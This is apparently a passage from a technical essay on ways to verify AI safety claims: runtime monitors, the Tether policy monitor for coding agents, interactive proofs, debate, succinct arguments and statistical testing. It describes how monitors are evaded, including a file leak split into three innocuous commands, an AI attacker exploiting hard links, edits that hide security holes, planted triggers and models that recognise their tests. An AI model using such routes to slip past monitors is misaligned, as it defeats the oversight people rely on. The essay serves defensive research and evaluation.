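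Such a monitor therefore cannot enforce liveness properties. For example, if a shop must serve every customer who has paid, the monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but the shop can still do nothing and never serve them. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it.

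The monitor itself is usually easy to certify. The rule "no messages after reading a file" needs one bit of memory, q, which starts at 0. The monitor sets q to 1 when the program reads a file, and halts the program if it tries to send a message while q is 1. A suitable inductive invariant is

q = 1 if the program has read a file, and no message has followed a read

The invariant holds at the start, when the program has neither read nor sent anything. A read sets q to 1. A message can leave only while q is 0, which means no read has happened yet. No other step affects the invariant. As with the spending ledger, the proof is the same for every program the monitor watches.

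We must still assume that the monitor sees every read and every message, and that the program cannot change q. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the definition of "message" has to include them all.

### Three harmless commands that leak a file

A monitor without memory can approve every step of a run that breaks the overall rule. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may read a company's inventory and may upload a status report, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent then issues three commands:

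1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory into the report file.
3. Upload the report.

Copying a file within the machine does no harm, and the first and third commands are identical. A rule applied to one command at a time must therefore either allow the leak or forbid all report uploads.

Tether solves this by giving each file a label, Public or Sensitive. A copy takes the label of its source, and the agent can upload only files labelled Public. The invariant for the whole series is

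every file with inventory data in it has the label Sensitive, and no inventory data has left the machine

Copying preserves the first part, because the label is copied along with the data. If the agent passed the inventory through 20 temporary files, the last one would still be Sensitive. Tether also labels the agent's working memory, so it treats anything the agent writes after reading a sensitive file as sensitive too. Uploading preserves the second part, because a file labeled Public contains no inventory data.

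The policy in the tests has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write Lean proofs that the policy maintains seven invariants over any number of actions. One is that data labeled Secret never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover actions such as "copy" and "upload", but Tether has to infer those from the low-level requests a command makes to the operating system. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's network traffic, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them.

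This inference has no proof, so Sistla and colleagues tested it with generated scripts and an AI attacker. The attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, which missed hard links (second names for the same file), among other things. It never succeeded against the third version.

They also compared Tether with Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands of Anthropic's Claude Code before they run:

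| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's perfect score needs some caution because Sistla and colleagues refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks and counted only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They also judge that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other are beyond any formal monitor, because recognising the harm requires understanding what the agent wrote. For example, an agent might add a security hole to a file it has permission to edit. Each edit is allowed, and nobody can state the invariant "this code contains no security hole" in terms of files and labels.

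Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's rates would block about 470 legitimate runs for every attack it stopped.

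## Interactive, cryptographic and statistical evidence in place of a proof

One can keep a broad claim and accept weaker evidence, instead of narrowing the claim or redesigning the system to keep the evidence certain. If a tiny chance of error is acceptable, a checker that can query a prover can confirm claims whose written proofs would be too long to store.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

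Suppose a circuit with two input bits does harm when

(x or y) and not x and not y

No input satisfies this formula. With four cases anyone can see that, but the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, confirms it by a method that also works for 80 bits. It starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab:

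P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

When x and y are bits, P is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The sum of P over the four inputs therefore counts the harmful ones, and the prover claims that this sum is 0. But P also has values at points such as x = 5, y = 3, which mean nothing to the circuit. The protocol depends on these points:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, supposedly P(z, 0) + P(z, 1). The honest answer is z − z². The checker adds its values at 0 and 1 and gets 0, as claimed.
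2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, where the polynomial gives −20. The prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends P(5, z), which is −20 + 36z − 16z². Its values at 0 and 1 are −20 and 0, so the sum is right.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 3, where this polynomial gives −56. It computes P(5, 3) from the formula, also gets −56, and accepts.

Deleting "and not y" from the formula makes x = 0, y = 1 harmful, so the true sum is 1. A prover who still claims 0 can't send the honest first polynomial, 1 − z², because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. If the prover sends z − z² again, the two polynomials agree only at z = 1, so at z = 5 its polynomial gives −20 instead of the true −24. To stay consistent, it sends −20 + 20z in the next round instead of the true −20 + 16z. At z = 3 this gives 40, but the checker computes the new formula's value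 at (5, 3) as 28 and rejects.

A cheating prover succeeds only if a random number happens to be a point where its false polynomial equals the true one, and two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Arithmetic is modulo a prime p that exceeds the number of inputs. Wu's *The sum-check protocol* bounds the cheater's chance of success at nd/p for n variables. With 40 variables, degree 100 and p = 2^61 − 1, that chance is less than 1 in 500 trillion, and the prover sends about 32 KB in total.

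The checker must reveal each number only after the prover has answered. A prover who knew the numbers in advance could choose false answers that agree with the correct ones at those points. A recording of the exchange is therefore weak evidence for anyone else, who can't tell whether the checker and prover agreed on the numbers beforehand.

### IP = PSPACE and the prover's costs

IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time checker can confirm through such a conversation with a prover. An honest prover must always be able to get a true claim accepted, and no prover may have more than a tiny chance of getting a false one accepted. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. Every coNP claim therefore has a short interactive confirmation, and so do PSPACE claims about agents that run indefinitely with finite memory.

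Shamir's protocol turns "for all" into a product and "there exists" into the polynomial for "or". Each quantifier can double the degree, so the protocol repeatedly replaces x² with x, which has the same value when x is 0 or 1. The number of rounds grows with the formula, and this is probably unavoidable. Wu shows that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for every coNP claim, Σ2 and Π2 would be equal, which few theorists expect.

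Interaction does not shorten the prover's search. According to a Georgetown University lecture on sum-check, the checker evaluates P once, while the prover's work can grow in proportion to 2^n. For an 80-variable formula, the messages are short, but an honest prover using this method could never finish computing them. A cleverer method can't always help either. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) notes that a polynomial-time prover for a coNP-complete problem would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

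Textbook provers are slow even on easy formulas because they go through every assignment. Czerner and colleagues estimate that a prover checking 10 million assignments a second could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes. Recent work therefore builds the protocol around algorithms that people use in practice.

*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive protocol for binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store logical functions. On the paper's test formulas, running the protocol took about 2.8 times as long as finding the answer. For the largest version of a domino-placing game, a rival tool's written proof took up 7.8 GB and took about 86 minutes to check. The interactive prover sent 139 MB, and the checker spent less than a second on it, with a chance of error below one in a billion. Checking the rival's proof took longer partly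 because its checker is written in Python.

The results for resolution proofs are more lopsided. Czerner and colleagues built a protocol around the 1960 Davis-Putnam procedure and tested it on 79 small formulas. Their checker never needed more than 0.2 milliseconds, while a standard checker took up to 347 milliseconds on proofs from the modern solver Kissat. But Kissat produced its proofs about 100,000 times faster than the interactive prover ran. If the trend in their data continued, a few kilobytes of messages could replace a petabyte proof. Nobody could run Davis-Putnam on a problem that large, though, so the protocol won't replace the two-petabyte proof about sums any time soon.

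### Debate when the judge is a person

At the end of sum-check, the checker works out P(5, 3), which it can do only because it has the formula. Many claims about AI depend on human judgement instead of a formula. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is fair, but can't judge a clause whose bits are 5 and 3, because real clauses are encoded in 0s and 1s. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box such as the lawyer's judgement. Adding a second prover who argues against the first restores the result.

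Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018. Two AI systems take opposite sides and narrow their disagreement until a person has to settle only one small point. In a debate over whether a controller can always prevent a power grid overload, one debater would choose the faults, the other would choose the responses, and the judge would look only at the final state. If both play perfectly, the correct side wins, so debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even with a black-box judge.

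However, perfect play may take exponential time. A debate about the 40-bit circuit lasts one move, in which the opponent either names a harmful input or names none. Naming none is good evidence that no harmful input exists only if the opponent would have found one and wanted to reveal it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists similar assumptions, namely that the debaters have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful.

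The 2023 paper reduces the honest side's work to polynomial time. In outline, one debater sets out a long computation, including predictions of what a person would say at each point, and the other picks a step to dispute. The person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is, and the honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem assumes that the AI can produce an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time, so it doesn't help with universal claims that have no such argument.

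### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, so debaters would rather split a claim into parts and examine only one. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice multiplies two huge primes and claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but he would have to factor it to say which range contains a factor. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which everyone knows that an argument has a flaw but nobody can locate it. It arose naturally in earlier experiments.

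*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from looking for the flaw to giving each part of the argument a probability. Here he might give every range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice then has to pick a probability she considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't locate the factor either, so she wins almost nothing.

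Their theorem guarantees that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice with effort comparable to hers, on average over the questions. It also guarantees that an honest Alice wins if she knows the right answer to every part of her argument and the argument is stable. Stability with parameter ρ means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, which gives ρ = 4.

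An argument that no input does harm is about as unstable as an argument can be. Suppose a contract is acceptable because each of its 1,024 clauses is fair. If exactly one clause, chosen at random, is unfair, each clause has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being unfair, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ = 1,024. Alice could instead halve the contract ten times, with ρ = 2 at each split. The theorem then guarantees her a reward of only 1/2^11, or 1/2,048. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the square of 2,048, a factor of about 4 million, so the AI systems might as well check every clause.

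When stability fails, the protocol tends to reject, so it remains sound but fails to verify some true claims. This guarantee depends on the main theorem being correct, and the theorem's original version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. The 2023 paper formalised one of its main theorems in Lean, which is a safer approach.

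These theorems don't show that trained models will play the honest strategies. Tests in 2023 and 2024 mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results as "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Questions in these datasets have known answers and seldom require searching through a trillion inputs, so the tests provide little evidence about the hard cases.

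Chen and colleagues do without the second debater when a computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The checker then needs to verify only some of the answers, on the order of 1/ε in one version of the protocol. They cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can work for every computation with a black box. The difficult cases are those in which one wrong answer changes the output, as in the contract with 1,024 clauses.

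### Succinct arguments

Cryptography can do away with the conversation as well as shorten the check. In a succinct argument, the prover carries out a long computation, then produces a short message which shows that it followed the rules. One classic design works as follows:

1. The prover records every step and encodes the record so that a single wrong step spoils many places in it.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the encoded record with a hash function. A hash tree combines fingerprints in pairs until one, typically 32 bytes long, stands for the whole record.
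3. The checker asks to see a few random places, and the prover supplies them with the fingerprints that connect them to the top of the tree.

The fingerprint commits the prover to the record before the prover sees the questions. Joe Kilian developed this approach in 1992, and Silvio Micali removed the need for interaction by having the prover derive the questions from the fingerprint. Anyone can check the resulting message later, which is not true of a recording of sum-check.

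However, the argument is sound only against cheaters with limited computing power. Many different records share the same 32-byte fingerprint, and a prover with unlimited power could find two and switch between them. Unlike a strictly sound proof checker, the verifier would therefore accept some messages for false claims, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one if the hash function is good.

Sum-check is useful here too. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest provers use it to reduce their two main kinds of work, committing to data and proving that the data is well formed. The prover's exponential work is harmless here because the variables only index the entries in the record. Forty variables can index a trillion entries, so the 2^40 evaluations are roughly proportional to the computation the prover had to do anyway.

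### One answer or every input

The most studied AI application is the proof of inference, which shows that a model with particular weights produced a particular output. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and each answer comes with an argument that ties it to that fingerprint. A customer can then tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model.

These proofs are small but slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and the proof was 183 KB and took 2.36 seconds to verify. The paper's own protocol reveals only the values along a path through the network. Preparing and checking the evidence each take milliseconds, but the message is larger, at a few megabytes, and a single check can miss an error in neurons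 off the path.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers by hashing what passes between them. Each layer's proof is at most about 7 KB for models as wide as GPT-2. With enough machines working in parallel, proving the whole model takes as long as proving its slowest layer.

A proof of inference can connect a certificate to a deployed system. If somebody had proved that a network with certain weights never does harm, customers of a chatbot on a company's servers could use proofs of inference to confirm that those weights produced their answers. But a proof for one email doesn't cover the next, and it doesn't show that the answer was good, because a model can run exactly as specified and still give dangerous advice.

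The other use is to compress a proof that already exists. The prover runs an ordinary proof checker on a long proof of a universal claim, then gives a succinct argument that the checker accepted it. The claim can cover every input, and the recipient never handles the long proof. But somebody must find that proof first, and the prover must process all of it. For the two-petabyte proof, producing the argument would take even more processor time than the 36 years that checking took. With some cryptographic methods, the recipient's work also grows with the length of the proof. Couillard and colleagues mention one such method, which hides the contents of a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

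### Three million clean trials

Sampling needs neither a proof nor a cooperative prover. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, 3 million trials without a failure give a bound of one in a million.

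Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many trials, because ln 20 is about 3 and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. But making the bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times daily.

The rule also provides little evidence about whether any harmful input exists. If the 40-bit circuit had a million harmful inputs, its failure rate would be just under one in a million, well within what the rule allows.

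A recipient who doesn't trust the tester has to repeat the trials or ask for proofs of inference. Proving 3 million answers one after another, at 388 seconds each, would take about 37 years.

The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose an email assistant always fails on messages in a certain format, which make up 1 in 10 million of the test emails. It has a 74% chance of passing all 3 million trials. If a popular program later adopts that format and 1% of real emails use it, the assistant will fail on that 1%. If every kind of input is at most r times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3r/n. Here r is 100,000, so the bound rises from one in a million to 10%.

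There is no useful r for a planted trigger, because an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can put it in every message. There is also no useful r if a model can recognise its tests.

The trials must also be independent. Three million emails made by rewording 3,000 originals may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials, for which the bound is one in a thousand. If the builder fixes each failure and reruns the same inputs, a final run without failures no longer supports the bound, because the builder has fitted the system to those inputs.

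### How the methods compare

Debate has its own row below because its soundness rests on the opponent as well as on the checker's questions.

| Method | Soundness | Prover's cost | Checker's cost | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check and related protocols | A tiny chance of error against any prover | Exponential in the worst case | Polynomial in the size of the formula, over many rounds | Any PSPACE claim written as a formula, including "no input does harm" |
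| Doubly-efficient debate | Holds if an able, honest opponent takes part | Polynomial, if a full argument exists | A fixed number of human judgements | Claims that depend on human judgement |
| Succinct argument | Holds against provers with limited computing power | At least the whole computation, often with a large overhead | Milliseconds to seconds in the examples above | One run of a model, or the existence of a long proof |
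| Sampling | A chosen chance of error, for the tested distribution only | None beyond access to the system | About 3/p runs to show a failure rate below p | Average failure rates |
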